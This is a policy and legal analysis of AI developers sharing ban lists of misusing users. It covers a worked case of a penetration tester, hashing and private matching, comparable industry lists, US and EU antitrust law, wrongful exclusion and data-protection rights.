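2. A reviewer grades the evidence. "Confirmed" would mean that the clinic denied giving permission, "probable" that several signs point the same way, and "suspected" that only an automated filter objected. Nobody has reached the clinic yet, so the reviewer chooses "probable".
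3. Anthropic runs her phone number through a formula that turns it into a fixed-length string, called a hash. It sends the exchange this string, the type of misuse, the grade and an expiry date. It doesn't send her name or her conversations.
4. Two months later, she applies to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue as an individual. OpenAI runs the phone number on her application through the same formula and finds a match.
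5. OpenAI reviews the case itself. It treats the match as a reason to ask questions, and asks her who authorized the work at the clinic.
6. She produces a letter showing that her client had bought the clinic and added it to the test. OpenAI confirms this with the clinic and approves her. With her consent, it sends the letter to Anthropic, which lifts the ban and withdraws the entry. The exchange then notifies any other developer that had found a match.

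The independent review in step 5 is the hardest part to do well. OpenAI can't see the conversations that led to the ban, so its reviewer may be tempted to rely on Anthropic's grade, and Anthropic would then be deciding the case for both companies. Asking Anthropic for the evidence would make the review more independent, but it would expose confidential work by the tester and her client. Asking the applicant for evidence first would expose less of that work, and she may have documents that Anthropic never saw.

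An expiry date and a correction procedure limit the damage from a wrong entry in a shared list of banned users, but someone listed by mistake may still lose two months of work before anyone reads her letter contesting the entry.

### Hashing and private matching

Anyone who knows the formula used to hash a ban list can recover phone numbers from it by hashing guesses and looking for matches, even though nobody can run the formula backward. A ten-digit phone number has at most ten billion possibilities, and a computer that tries ten million a second would get through them all in under 17 minutes. Email addresses are more varied, but criminals and marketers already hold long lists of real ones. The same computer could hash a billion addresses in 100 seconds and check which of them are on the ban list.

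Adding a secret key to the formula keeps outsiders from testing guesses, but the developers need the same key to find matches, so any member could still test guesses against the others' bans. Changing a single character in an email address also produces a completely different hash, so a banned user can avoid a match by using a new address. That is far easier than keeping a curious employee from decoding the old one.

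Private matching offers better protection because it lets two companies find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, Anthropic picks a secret number a, and OpenAI picks a secret number b. They treat each hash h as a number and do all arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes the secrets impractical to recover.

Anthropic raises every hash on its ban list to the power a and sends OpenAI the results. OpenAI raises its applicant's hash to the power b and sends that to Anthropic, which raises it to the power a and returns it. OpenAI then raises each value on Anthropic's list to the power b. The order of the two steps doesn't matter:

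(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The applicant's final value therefore matches a value on the list only if the identifiers are the same. OpenAI learns whether this applicant is on the list and how long the list is. Anthropic learns only that OpenAI checked somebody. OpenAI needs Anthropic's help for every new guess, so a limit on the number of checks would stop it from testing a billion addresses.

Private matching mostly protects the privacy of people who don't match. Once OpenAI finds a match, it knows that Anthropic banned that person. Private matching also makes corrections harder, because Anthropic doesn't know which developers found its entry and can't tell them when it withdraws the ban. Those developers would have to recheck refused applicants at regular intervals.

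### Three designs from other fields

Technology companies run two systems for sharing warnings about terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and biosecurity researchers have proposed a third for synthetic DNA. All three let each company decide how to deal with its own customers, but they differ in how much information companies reveal.

| | Terrorist content database | Lantern | DNA-order database |
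|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In operation | In operation since 2023 | Proposal |
| What companies submit | Hashes of images, videos and documents | Web addresses, hashes, keywords and account details | Reports of possible split orders and other suspicious behavior |
| Who can consult it | Member companies with a sharing agreement | Approved participants | The third party that runs it |
| What follows a match | Each member applies its own policies | Each participant investigates before acting | Not specified |
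| Published results | About 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024 | Action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 | None |

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared database of hashes. When a member finds a terrorist video, it submits a hash that contains no user data and no link to the platform where the video appeared. Other members can then use the hash to look for copies. According to GIFCT (2025), the database covered about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024, and adding a hash does not automatically remove content from any member's platform. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that joined in 2025.

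For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be a shared library of jailbreaks, which the Frontier Model Forum's members already seem to have in some form. GIFCT's experience suggests that members can't be relied on to correct errors in such a library. GIFCT members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Most of that feedback was positive, but it is weak evidence that the other labels are accurate.

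Lantern goes much further toward identifying people. Its signals can include a name, date of birth, gender or contact information, as BSR noted in its human rights assessment of the program. By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 participants, three of them financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, but only 6,941, or about 0.7%, were account information.

Shared account details can reveal connections that a company wouldn't find by itself. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man distributing abuse material, and the payments company Block used them to find a network of 18 Cash App accounts. In another, signals from Meta helped the gaming platform Roblox identify alternate accounts of a user it had already banned.

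The 31,500 accounts are a minimum, since companies report their results voluntarily. The figure also excludes actions that the company sharing the signal had already taken. The Tech Coalition doesn't report how many of the counted actions were mistakes, so the figure is better evidence that the signals are useful than that they are accurate. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but some were deleted only because their retention period had ended.

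Like the hypothetical ban exchange, Lantern requires a person to review each signal before a company uploads it, and the recipient must find a violation of its own policies before it acts. Lantern also limits who receives the most sensitive information. If the suspected offender is a child, companies share the details only with the platform directly involved.

Lantern's design might not work as well for AI developers. Companies broadly agree that child sexual abuse is forbidden, and an abusive image is strong evidence in itself. Requests for exploits can have legitimate or malicious purposes, so a developer that shares a ban would often be sharing its opinion about the user's purpose. Lantern is therefore a better model for sharing information about confirmed attacks than about suspicious prompts.

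The DNA proposal addresses customers who hide a dangerous order by buying harmless-looking fragments from several companies and joining them later, so that no company sees the whole sequence. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology designate a third party to collect and analyze reports of possible split orders. DNA companies would have no direct access to the database of reports and couldn't inspect customers' orders with other companies. Hopkins expects that Congress would have to fund the system.

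Malicious users can similarly split a task among AI models, and sharing bans wouldn't catch them if no developer saw enough to justify a ban. A third party that received parts of the task from several developers might catch them. But conversations are much harder to fit together than DNA fragments, and they also contain trade secrets and personal details. That would make the third party's collection very attractive to thieves, so it would make sense to start with a narrow category, such as requests that developers have already flagged as serious biological threats.

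### What sharing cannot catch

Sharing information helps only after a developer notices misuse. If the few flags that the man in Addis Ababa triggered didn't lead to a ban, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had nothing to put on a shared list. Developers can find even less evidence of misuse by customers with zero data retention.

After a ban, most of the benefit depends on whether the user keeps the same identifiers. Let p be the chance that another developer would approve the banned user without any warning, s the chance that the user's identifiers match the list, and d the chance that the reviewer refuses after a match. The user then gets approved with probability

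p(1 − s · d)

Suppose p is 50% and d is 90%. If 40% of banned users keep the phone number or email address on the list, banned users' overall chance of approval falls from 50% to 32%. If more of them change these details and only 10% still match, it falls only to 45.5%. A government ID is harder to replace. If developers compared IDs instead and 80% of banned users matched, the chance would fall to 14%.

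These rates are illustrative, but they show why an exchange would suit trusted access programs better than ordinary accounts. Vetted individuals usually have to prove who they are, while the resellers in Anthropic's distillation case could keep opening new accounts. But matching on documents would make the exchange much more intrusive and still wouldn't catch a criminal who recruits a colleague with a clean record.

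Someone using a stolen account passes every check against the ban list because the identifiers belong to an honest user. If a developer then bans the account without discovering the theft, it adds the victim's details to the list instead of the thief's. Physical security keys, which make accounts harder to steal, address this problem better than any exchange of information between developers.

Developers outside the exchange would also remain open to banned users. The Forum planned to test sharing with other frontier AI companies, but the six named participants don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. BSR observed in its work on Lantern that offenders may move to smaller platforms with fewer resources for moderation. Small AI developers could therefore gain the most from shared warnings, but they may also lack the staff to investigate a match before acting on it.

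An exchange also can't stop a banned user from running an open-weight model on their own hardware, though companies that host such models for customers could join it.

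## What antitrust law allows competing developers to agree

US antitrust law probably lets AI developers exchange threat indicators and write a common minimum standard for vetting. Courts would be much more suspicious of an agreement to refuse everyone on a shared ban list, even if the developers wanted to prevent harm. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arrangements between AI developers, so the best guide is older cases about other industries.

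### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It takes at least two parties to violate it, so Anthropic can ban a penetration tester on its own, even unfairly, without doing so. Section 2 limits what a company may do alone, but only if the company has a monopoly or is close to getting one.

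Developers can also arrive at the same rules lawfully. OpenAI could read Anthropic's list of accepted credentials and adopt it because it looks sensible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone isn't enough to support a claim of conspiracy. But if OpenAI promises to adopt the list provided that Google does too, the companies have an agreement, even if it's unwritten. A rule they adopt through the Frontier Model Forum could also count, because an industry body's decisions can be agreements among its members.

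Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", because these almost always harm competition. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts won't consider whether the fixed prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show substantial harm to competition. If she does, the companies have to show that the agreement also benefits competition. She can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. A successful private plaintiff recovers three times her losses, which helps explain why company lawyers are cautious.

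### When a joint refusal is a boycott

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), makers of women's clothing had tried to stop cheap copies of their designs by agreeing not to sell to shops that stocked them. Their guild sent shoppers into stores to look for violations, ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and kept the names of uncooperative retailers on red cards. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott, holding that it would not have been justified even if copying had been illegal.

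A binding ban list would look uncomfortably like the Guild's red cards, especially in cases of adversarial distillation, where the banned customer is a competitor accused of copying. The developers have better arguments than the dressmakers did, because distillation often involves fraudulent accounts and can spread dangerous capabilities, but the Guild also believed it was fighting theft.

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop alleged that the chain store next door had persuaded manufacturers and distributors to stop supplying the shop, or to supply it only on worse terms. The defendants pointed out that hundreds of other shops nearby sold appliances, so customers had plenty of choice. The Court let the claim go ahead anyway, reasoning that a boycott isn't acceptable merely because its victim is too small to matter to the economy. A consultant with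 only three clients could make the same argument if competing AI developers agreed to ban them.

Later cases made courts less likely to condemn boycotts outright. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers expelled a member without explanation or a hearing. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court added that per se treatment is generally limited to cases where companies with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

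Procedure matters less than *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) might suggest. The exchange ordered its members to cut their private phone lines to a Texas securities dealer and wouldn't tell him why. It argued that federal law gave it the job of regulating its members, but the Court held that this didn't excuse a boycott imposed without notice or a hearing. In *Northwest*, the Court explained that a fair hearing can't make a per se illegal agreement lawful, and the lack of one doesn't make a lawful agreement illegal. *Silver* would be most relevant if Congress authorized an official ban exchange without mentioning antitrust, because developers might then have to offer a hearing to rely on that authority.

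### Sharing indicators, setting a minimum, refusing together

If Anthropic sent OpenAI the network addresses behind a burst of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI decided for itself what to do, a court would almost certainly judge the exchange under the rule of reason. The closest precedent is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), where cement companies had told one another about contractors who might be cheating them and customers who were behind on their bills. The Supreme Court found no violation, partly because the companies hadn't agreed on whom to refuse credit.

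The antitrust risk rises if the exchange also includes commercial data. A report from Anthropic that an account made 40,000 near-identical requests helps OpenAI search its records. The report doesn't need to include the price the customer paid, the size of the contract or the date of Anthropic's next release. The companies could use those facts to compete less. FDD warns that cooperation against distillation could involve large amounts of user data, or information that developers use to set prices.

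Courts are also likely to apply the rule of reason to a common minimum standard, but it matters who writes the standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association was deciding whether its electrical code, which many governments adopt as law, should permit plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 new members to attend the vote, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. It accepted that private standards can help competition if experts judge products on the merits and the procedures keep interested members from biasing the result.

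Established security firms could likewise pack the committee that writes a vetting standard. The antitrust risk grows if developers also agree to refuse everyone who fails the standard. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that an industry association had unfairly denied its gas burner a seal of approval and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Court held that this was a valid boycott claim. Developers would be safer if the standard were voluntary and each could still accept other evidence. Under a 2004 law, courts must judge qualifying standards bodies by the rule of reason, and those that notify the government are spared triple damages. These protections don't extend to the companies that take part.

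Under the third design, the developers promise to refuse everyone on the list. Most banned users are customers rather than competitors, and the refusal isn't meant to stop them from dealing with a rival, so a court might well decline to apply the per se rule after *Indiana Federation of Dentists*. The developers would still have trouble defending the promise under the rule of reason, because they could get most of the safety benefit from a less restrictive agreement to share the warning and let each company review the case. The promise to refuse adds little beyond preventing a developer from reaching a different decision.

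Excluding rivals would make a per se ruling more likely. Google sells security services, so it could benefit if a list it helped maintain excluded a competing security firm. Market share also matters, because if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the only source of the strongest hacking models, a joint refusal would cut a firm off from those models entirely. The developers might reply that the firm can download an open-weight model, but so can a malicious user, which undermines the safety reason for the ban.

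### Whether safety is a defense

Under Section 1, courts generally consider an agreement's safety benefits only to the extent that they affect competition. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a court may not ask whether competition is bad for the public.

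The Indiana dentists made a similar argument about quality. They had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that an insurer relying on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for care that a patient needed. The Court replied that the dentists' belief that customers would make unwise choices with the information didn't justify jointly withholding it, and it found little evidence for their fear.

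Developers therefore can't defend a joint refusal just by showing that it prevents cyberattacks. A stronger defense is that cooperation improves what they sell. For example, if shared indicators reduce fraud, a developer may be able to approve honest applicants it would otherwise have refused. That increases the supply of restricted capabilities, which benefits competition. The argument is much weaker for a binding ban list, whose purpose is to reduce the number of customers served.

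Some antitrust experts oppose changing the current law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a panel whether an agreement to slow the release of AI capabilities needs special protection. One respondent warned that weighing safety against competitive harm may conflict with *Professional Engineers*, is beyond the antitrust agencies' expertise, and could lead them to accept many other social goals as excuses.

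### Guidance and protection now in force

In April 2014 the federal antitrust enforcers, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. The agencies wrote that antitrust law was not a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing and should not become one, as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). They reasoned that threat data is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement applies well to sharing network addresses and attack methods, but it doesn't approve joint decisions about customers.

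In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had included a safety zone for ventures whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading developers might not have qualified for that zone, so the bigger loss for them was the guidelines' general explanation of how the agencies judge joint projects.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines. The FTC asked whether new guidance should address subjects such as information and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to cover AI safety and security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and most of the Chamber's panel on AI was still hoping for guidance in November. The inquiry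 has drawn many comments, but the agencies have apparently not issued new guidelines.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection while it remains in force. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber-threat indicators, or helping one another against cyber threats, for cybersecurity purposes. A stopgap keeps the Act in force until December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A House spending bill introduced on December 8 would extend it to March 19, but the Act has already lapsed several times in two years (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Longer renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants it to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing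 law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The Act covers only some AI misuse. If a user uses Claude to break into a clinic's network, the technical signs of that attack plausibly qualify as threat indicators. A user who asks for help with a pathogen isn't threatening a computer system, so the Act wouldn't cover a warning about her. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it might not cover the conduct behind some bans. And it expressly doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to refuse banned users.

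The FTC's recent action on advertising shows how it may view such agreements. In 2025 it allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Each advertiser could still choose where to spend its own money. A year earlier, an advertisers' initiative on "brand safety" had shut down within days of an antitrust suit by the social network X, which accused its members of a boycott. Neither event settled the law, since Omnicom agreed to its condition and the initiative closed before any ruling. But they suggest that calling a joint refusal to serve certain users a safety measure wouldn't protect it from investigation, especially if those users could claim political bias.

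### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that restrict competition by object or effect. A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that the authorities don't have to prove its effects. Even then, the agreement is allowed if the companies prove that it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. Safety gains could count as progress, but the developers would need evidence on all four points.

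The Court of Justice distinguished sharing a record from acting on it together. *Asnef-Equifax* (2006) concerned a Spanish register that let lenders see which borrowers had failed to repay. The Court found that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the lenders' identities stay hidden and every lender can use it on equal terms. An exchange among three developers might fail the condition on market concentration.

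In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of a Czech currency-exchange company. One bank argued that the company had been operating in Slovakia illegally. The Court held that this was irrelevant, because enforcing the law is the job of public authorities. Most banned AI users don't compete with developers as the company did with the banks, but the ruling is still a serious obstacle to a binding ban list.

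The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, are more favorable to common standards. An agreement normally raises no competition concerns if anyone can help write the standard, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is fair. In their chapter on environmental and social goals, the guidelines also allow databases of suppliers with good or bad practices, provided that companies remain free to deal with any of them. A ban exchange that only warns its members has much the same structure, although it contains more sensitive information about individuals.

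### Useful cooperation or cover for a cartel

According to Just Security, antitrust uncertainty is a central reason that leading developers don't cooperate more. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model may need to call the rival that day, but the company's lawyers can't approve the call quickly because its legality depends heavily on the facts. Startups have even less money for legal reviews. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

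The International Center for Law & Economics notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models for safety in 2025, they tested only models they had already released. It suggests that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. It also quotes Anthropic as wanting greater clarity on whether developers can collaborate on safety standards.

This evidence is credible but comes largely from companies that would benefit from legal protection. The contributors to Just Security also helped develop the exemption they recommend. The Forum's existing exchange shows that uncertainty hasn't stopped cooperation altogether. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate suggests.

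Critics worry that competitors will use safety to keep others out. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1. Its members share technical data and best practices, and Google, for instance, could secure its own browser with Mythos Preview before rival browser makers could do the same. Singh also noted that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as potentially too dangerous, but releasing it didn't cause the harm the company had warned of.

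Anthropic may choose its own customers, so Singh's boycott argument works under Section 1 only if the members helped decide whom to leave out. The concern about what the members share is stronger, because they include direct competitors.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

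Those who say antitrust law discourages cooperation and those who worry about cartels are mostly describing different agreements. The best examples of lost cooperation involve technical warnings, which the law already treats fairly leniently, so clearer guidance would do little harm. The cartel worry applies mainly to joint decisions about when to release a model and whom to serve, and lawyers' caution about those decisions may be justified.

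### What an exemption or a review letter would settle

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information or assist each other in addressing listed AI risks, including substantial help with biological or offensive cyber weapons and distillation by companies from China and three other countries. They could also agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the DOJ in writing.

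A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could get an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The bill is ambiguous about ban lists. A summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists boycotts among the things the bill doesn't protect, but in the bill's text that exclusion applies only to the exchange of information. Developers could argue that a joint refusal to serve banned users is an agreement to limit the "use" of AI, which the other exemption covers. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the exclusion to both exemptions. The bill also doesn't include customer lists among the exchanges it rules out, although the 2015 Act names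 them.

Whether Congress will pass an antitrust exemption for AI developers is uncertain. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state can authorize AI companies to coordinate on safety despite federal antitrust law. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state would have to adopt a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervise what the companies did.

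A business review letter is a more modest option. Companies describe a plan to the DOJ before they start, and the DOJ states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) reports that the DOJ announced the return of these letters on July 8. Singh notes that the DOJ used them during the COVID-19 pandemic to clear joint efforts by medical suppliers fairly quickly.

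| Protection | Status | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Does it cover a joint refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 agency statement | Policy on cyber-threat sharing | No | No |
| 2015 Act | In force until December 11 unless extended | Antitrust claims over covered sharing | No |
| Business review letter | Program restarting | No | Only if the DOJ reviews that plan |
| Proposed Senate bill | Introduced, not law | Antitrust claims, if companies prove the exemption applies | Unclear |
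| State authorization | Proposal | Federal antitrust claims, if the state supervises | Depends on the state's law |

A letter from the DOJ wouldn't bind a court, a state or the European Commission, and the DOJ could later change its position. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. A ban exchange would run for years, so its members could wait for a letter. To apply, they would have to tell the DOJ exactly what they planned to share and whether a match would require any member to refuse service.

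## Wrongful and lasting exclusion through shared ban lists

Even a lawful ban exchange would spread developers' mistakes along with their warnings. A researcher whom OpenAI wrongly removes today can still apply to Anthropic. But if Anthropic and Google refused everyone on a shared list, she would lose access to all three companies' restricted models, and might stay excluded long after OpenAI had corrected its records.

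### How a shared list could have spread OpenAI's error

Around August 19, 2026, some individual users of Daybreak Blue lost access to it. One had received approval only the day before, while others had used it for weeks. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, several wrote that they had received no warning. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. In its apology, OpenAI did not say whether the fault in its verification process had cancelled valid approvals or granted mistaken ones that the company then withdrew.

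Reapplying didn't work for everyone. Some users reported failing three times and then being unable to start another attempt. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user wrote that Support had confirmed the fault and told them to reapply, but then called the new refusal "definitive". These are the users' own accounts, and some of the refusals may have been correct. The users could still try another developer.

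Suppose the developers had been running an exchange that recorded every loss of vetted access as a ban, and that each member refused anyone on it. A researcher loses Blue in the morning and applies to Anthropic in the afternoon. Anthropic refuses her because she is listed. OpenAI emails her an apology but doesn't tell the exchange. She reapplies to OpenAI, fails, and gets a second entry. Anthropic's refusal becomes a third. Google then finds three adverse records from two companies, all caused by one fault at OpenAI, and its reviewer could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

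Developers would prevent most of this by listing only people they had found misusing a model and never listing a refusal that relied on the list itself. A short wait before sharing would also help. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) describes how OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts for almost three hours in June. An exchange that copied suspensions instantly would have shared them before OpenAI could fix them.

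### Why most matches could be honest people

Even a fairly accurate list can flag mostly honest people, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. The list flags 40 of the 100, but it also wrongly matches 0.5% of the other 99,900, or about 500 people. Of the roughly 540 people flagged, only about 7% are malicious.

The damage depends on what developers do with a match. The table compares automatic refusal with careful review and hurried review. Careful reviewers refuse 90% of the malicious applicants they see and clear 95% of the honest ones. Hurried reviewers refuse 95% of the malicious applicants but clear only half of the honest ones. These rates are also illustrative.

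| Response to a match | Malicious applicants refused | Honest applicants refused | Malicious share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | 40 | 500 | 7% |
| Hurried review | 38 | 250 | 13% |
| Careful review | 36 | 25 | 59% |

Careful review admits four more malicious applicants than automatic refusal, but also 475 more honest ones. If each case takes two hours, the reviews take about 1,080 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. It seems a large developer could afford that, though perhaps not a small one. Better matching would also help, since about 44% of the people flagged would be malicious if the list wrongly matched only 0.05% of honest applicants.

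The example counts only mistaken matches, but some of the original bans will also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the second half, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 for every 100 appeals. A shared list that added every ban immediately would have included those 1,700. The 3% is not an error rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and reviewers can uphold wrong bans. The figures also cover ordinary accounts rather than vetted users.

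### Two lists that already exist

Mastercard has run a list of terminated merchants, called MATCH, for decades. A shop that wants to take card payments signs up with an acquirer, a company that processes those payments. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the acquirer to search MATCH before accepting the shop. If the acquirer later drops the shop and has reason to believe that a problem listed in the rules exists, such as fraud or insolvency, it must add the shop to MATCH within five days.

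A MATCH entry lasts five years. An acquirer may still accept a listed merchant, so the entry is formally only a warning. But Mastercard can penalize an acquirer for failing to list a merchant, while an acquirer that enters wrong data mainly risks a penalty if it doesn't correct the data within a reasonable time. An acquirer that is unsure whether to list a merchant therefore has a reason to do so.

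Britain's Cifas database covers people as well as businesses. According to Cifas, its members include most banks, credit providers and telecommunications companies. *Fraudscape 2026* (Cifas, 2026) reports that members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most ever in one year. A member may record a fraud marker only if it has "clear, relevant and rigorous evidence" for a reasonable suspicion of fraud. The marker can stay in the database for six years.

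The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, explains in *DRN-6094969* that Cifas tells members to respond to a marker with more checks, not automatic refusal. But the Ombudsman's guide *Fraud markers* warns that a mistaken marker can still leave someone unable to open a bank account or get a mortgage. A ban exchange that only advised its members to investigate could also lead to wrongful refusals, because refusing someone takes less work than investigating.

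### How listings go wrong

If the reason given for a ban is vague, the next company can imagine something worse than what happened. "Policy violation" could mean that a user extorted a hospital or that she shared a password. MATCH uses numbered reasons, some with exact thresholds. For example, an acquirer can list a merchant for excessive chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) only if these exceed 1.5% of sales over three months and total at least $5,000. Even so, The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes an acquirer that listed a merchant whose chargebacks were below the limits.

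A second case in that article is closer to retaliation. An acquirer dropped a merchant that was facing public controversy and listed it for fraud, although the merchant had committed none. The acquirer later withdrew the entry and acknowledged that it had acted only to protect its own reputation. The magazine's cases are anonymous and come from the lawyers who won them, so they show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often.

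AI safety testers could face the same problem. A tester who tries to make a model break its rules sends many of the same requests as an attacker. If she publishes the results, she embarrasses the company that decides whether to ban her. The company might ban her to punish her or because it mistakes her for a criminal. Other developers couldn't tell which reason applied from an entry that said "jailbreaking".

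Political pressure could also put people on a list. If developers had recorded foreign users as banned during the brief US restriction on Anthropic's models in June, the entries could have outlasted the order. An official could press a single developer to list a critic, and the exchange would share that entry with every member.

People can be mistaken for someone on a shared list even when nobody acts in bad faith. In MATCH, an owner's first and last name are enough for a possible match. The software also looks for names that sound alike, such as "Lee" and "Leigh", or that differ by a typing error. This helps detect people who change a letter to avoid being found, but it also flags unrelated people with similar names. Mastercard has a separate code for identity theft and warns acquirers that the real person may not know that anyone used her name. Cifas searches can also match a phone number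 or email address that appears in someone else's case.

Finally, an entry can remain after the reason for it is gone. In another Green Sheet case, a payment processor froze two accounts by mistake and restored them, but the MATCH entries remained until someone documented the contradiction. A time limit on one list may not help if the entry is also on other lists. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5827642* concerns a man whom Santander reported when he was about 18. Cifas removed the marker early after changing its retention rules, but Santander's entry stayed in a second database, National Hunter, and he still struggled to open accounts. The Ombudsman found the original report fair, but a wrongly listed person would have had the same trouble.

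### Data-protection rights in the EU and UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to a ban list that covers people in the EU to whom developers offer services, even if the developers are American. The UK has its own version. Both laws give rights to living individuals, so a testing firm couldn't use them to challenge its own entry, but its partners could challenge entries about themselves.

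Hashing the identifiers probably wouldn't avoid the law, since the point of the exchange is to recognize particular people. Developers would need a legal basis, most likely a "legitimate interest" in preventing misuse that outweighs the harm to the people listed. Cifas' private members rely on this basis. A 2025 UK law makes crime prevention a recognized interest, which spares organizations the usual balancing assessment, according to the law firm Tenet Law. A list of people who broke into computer networks might qualify, but a list of people who only broke a developer's terms would be harder to justify.

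People on a ban list can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to its use and sometimes have it erased. An organization that corrects or erases data must generally tell everyone who received it. An organization that gets personal data from a third party must normally notify the person the data describes within a month, but it can withhold notice if giving it would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. These rights aren't absolute, and a developer could argue that its interest in security overrides a request for erasure.

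A larger uncertainty is how the GDPR treats accusations of crime. Private organizations can generally process data about criminal offenses only where EU or national law authorizes it. An entry accusing someone of breaking into a clinic's network may well count as such data. National rules differ, so an exchange might be lawful in one EU country but not in another.

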